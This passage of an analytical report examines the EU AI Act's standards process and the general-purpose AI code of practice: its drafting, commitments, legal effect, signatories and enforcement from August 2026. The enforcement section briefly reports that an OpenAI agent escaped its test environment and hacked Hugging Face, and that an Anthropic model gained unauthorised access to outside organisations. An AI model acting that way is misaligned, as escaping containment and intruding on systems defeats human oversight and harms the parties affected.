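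Supporters of the system point to three controls: consensus among experts, voting by national institutes and the Commission's review. The October 2025 measures weakened the first two for the most delayed drafts, which makes the review more important. The Commission is willing to reject unsuitable texts, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. But it says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. So if several limits on unequal error rates could each satisfy the AI Act, JTC 21 chooses between them.

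The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review before approval was meaningful. She also urged the Commission to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

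## The general-purpose AI code, 2023 to 2026

Developers of general-purpose AI models depend on a code of practice, an instrument that neither the Commission, the Council nor the Parliament had proposed for the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover such models.

### How codes entered the AI Act

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted both the Council and the Parliament to add rules. The Council wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, and the Parliament wanted separate duties for "foundation models". In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and compulsory documents describing each model, and said European standards could follow later.

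Under the EU's 2003 definition, self-regulation has no legal effect, so it cannot be mandatory. The final law uses co-regulation instead. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes that supply the detail. The negotiators left no public record, but Article 56 probably originated in the three governments' paper.

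### Who wrote the code

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The European Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office without pay, chaired the working groups and wrote the text, whereas platforms and advertisers had written the 2018 disinformation code themselves. Unlike JTC 21, which drafts standards by consensus, the chairs could adopt rules that most participants opposed.

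The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The second draft included key performance indicators, which the final text omits. The third had 18 commitments, which the chairs cut to 12. They missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final version on 10 July. Tech Policy Press' *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready* attributes the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. A week before publication, 46 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August 2025.

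Critics objected to the providers' privileged access. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly met the chairs in four large plenary sessions where few people could speak. Critics also objected to late deletions. The third draft would have made developers check the origin of copyrighted data they obtained from others, but the final text dropped this measure. Lawyers quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* regard the omission as a blind spot. A developer must keep its own web crawlers away from piracy sites, but it could still buy a dataset that someone else had copied from one.

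Article 56(3) gives some support to providers' greater access, since it invites them to "participate" in drafting, while others may "support the process". Providers also know their models best and are the only companies the duties bind. The chairs were free to meet any other group that asked. These arguments justify consulting providers more closely, but they do not explain the deletion, which appeared in no published draft. In a statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs wrote that they tried to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". They had signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030, so they need the AI Office's permission to discuss the details.

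### The twelve commitments

The code has three chapters:

- Transparency has one commitment. The provider documents each model on a standard form, keeps the form up to date, and gives the relevant parts to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model.
- Copyright also has one commitment. The provider adopts a copyright policy, crawls only content it can lawfully access, respects machine-readable refusals by rights holders, works to prevent infringing outputs and handles complaints.
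- Safety and Security has ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses risks, and decides whether they are acceptable. It adopts safety and security measures, sends the AI Office a report on each model, assigns responsibility for risk within the company, reports serious incidents and keeps records.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that always need attention under the safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators with adequate access to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a provider can do without them if its model is comparably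 safe to one already assessed or if the provider cannot find any after "reasonable efforts".

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the three measures of Commitment 8, which covers responsibility within the provider. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to assign four tasks: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must describe this division in its safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

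An AI Office official could check from documents and interviews whether a company has assigned the four tasks. It is harder to judge whether a risk team has enough computing power, because the measure sets no minimum, and harder still to verify that a company has a healthy culture. The Commission's publication finds that Measure 8.1 needs the most clarification and offers a checklist for it.

### What a signatory gains

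Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Adherence brings no presumption of conformity, although the Commission would find it awkward to argue that the code was deficient after publicly assessing it as adequate.

The European Commission also promises signatories simpler supervision, focused on whether they keep their commitments. In the first year, if signatories had not yet fully implemented the code, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

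Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code, and it has said that it may reduce a fine because of commitments the provider has carried out. Article 101 does not list breach of a code as a ground for a fine, although *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* warns that signatories might face additional penalties for breaking their commitments. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model.

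A provider that does not adhere to the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission expects the provider to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The Commission also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, as they can from the disinformation code. When the text changes, the AI Office will invite them to sign the new version.

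### The dispute over approval

The 2024 Act referred to an "approved" code without defining approval, and Article 56(6) contained two procedures that could count as approval. In one, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their findings. In the other, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act, a formal decision that involves a committee of Member States, and give it general validity across the EU.

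Only the provision on implementing acts used the word "approve", and the Commission's published answers at first seemed to require such an act before providers could rely on the code. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission instead said that a favourable adequacy assessment was enough. The Commission and the Board each published an assessment on 1 August 2025 and found the code adequate. If an implementing act had been required, the companies that had signed the code could not yet have relied on it.

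The Act did not define general validity either. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* compares it to a mechanism in German labour law that extends a collective agreement to every employer in a sector. On that reading, the code would have bound even companies that had refused to sign it. On a narrower reading, the code would have remained evidence of compliance, but companies could not have demonstrated compliance in any other way. The General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 is clearer. A data protection authority approves a code of conduct, adherence to it helps to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can separately give it general validity.

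In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI removed the AI Act's provision for approving codes of practice and giving them general validity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. In recital 41 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council explained that formal approval is unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They added that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), evidently in error for Article 55(2).

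The Omnibus did not amend Article 53(4), which still uses the word "approved". A recital cannot change an article, but now that the implementing act is gone, the only sensible reading of "approved" is a favourable adequacy assessment. The Commission can no longer extend a successful code to companies that refuse to sign, but it can still adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

The same changes apply to a second code, under Article 50(7), on marking AI-generated content. It helps providers mark AI output so that software can detect it, and businesses and public bodies label deepfakes they make with AI. The marking and labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to comply with the marking rule.

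### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories to the whole code in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many small companies. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of the most advanced AI the code covers, because any provider, or potential future provider, can sign. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

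OpenAI can use the code as evidence that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. If the AI Office doubts that one of OpenAI's models is safe, it can start by comparing the company's framework and model report with the code's commitments. A broken commitment would be a reason to investigate, but the Commission would still have to prove an infringement of the Act before fining OpenAI for the breach. The code also does not replace the public summary of training data, which every provider must publish using the Commission's template.

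xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It can use that chapter as evidence for its Article 55 duties but must find other ways to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright. The Act does not expressly foresee this choice. Article 56(7) allows the reverse, in which a provider whose models pose no systemic risk limits itself to the Article 53 duties. The Commission accepted xAI's partial signature anyway, and it treats any chapter that a provider leaves out as a lost benefit. The code therefore works much like three separate codes.

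Meta declined to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. Meta's refusal is lawful and leaves its duties unchanged. To satisfy Article 55, it could submit its own safety framework and test results, with a comparison that shows where they match the code and justifies any differences. Because Meta did not sign, it can drop a measure it considers excessive without breaking a commitment, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its remaining measures are adequate.

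### Enforcement from August 2026

Signatories discuss the code's application with the AI Office in a taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they considered clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The meeting also covered what developers must tell rights holders about their web crawlers. The AI Office can use these meetings to influence how signatories read the code without changing its text.

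The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

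In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. That fits the promise of lighter supervision for signatories, although she did not say that signing was the reason.

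OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny from the AI Office even though they had signed the code. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency dpa-AFX also reported the Commission's demand in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

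Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exemption applies, the Commission could not fine a company under Article 55 for its conduct during a test, even if the company had broken a security commitment in the code. The exemption would be a weaker defence for a model already on the market, and the incidents might also reveal faults in the safeguards that a company uses for its released models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had insisted in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He was describing the Commission's powers over models in general, so his statement does not settle how far the exemption extends.

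### Can the AI Office check what providers declare?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Critics doubt that the office can verify what providers declare. The office can demand documents and access to models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But a small team cannot repeat every developer's safety tests, so much of its work will depend on the companies' own reports. The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but does not specify an amount.

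The companies' published safety frameworks also contain few promises that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious decisions, including whether to pause development.

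These scores do not measure compliance with the code, because the criteria are stricter in places and the study examined written commitments, not conduct. Some of the scores are still relevant to Commitment 8. Only Anthropic described in detail a position like that of an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies had time to improve before enforcement began, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

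*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared company documents directly with the code and reached a more favourable result. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. It used the numbering of the third draft, which had 16 safety commitments, and said that its findings did not indicate legal compliance. A relevant passage shows that a measure has a precedent in the industry, but the company may have adopted only part of the measure.

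Signing the code seems to make little difference to what the public learns about a model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gave signatories' models an average transparency score of 27.6, against 26.3 for other models. Signatories disclosed more about use and deployment but less about training data and energy. The other group probably contained more models with downloadable weights, and releasing those involves publishing some of this information anyway. The comparison is also a weak test of the code, because the transparency chapter mainly covers documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the models, and the public does not see most of those documents.
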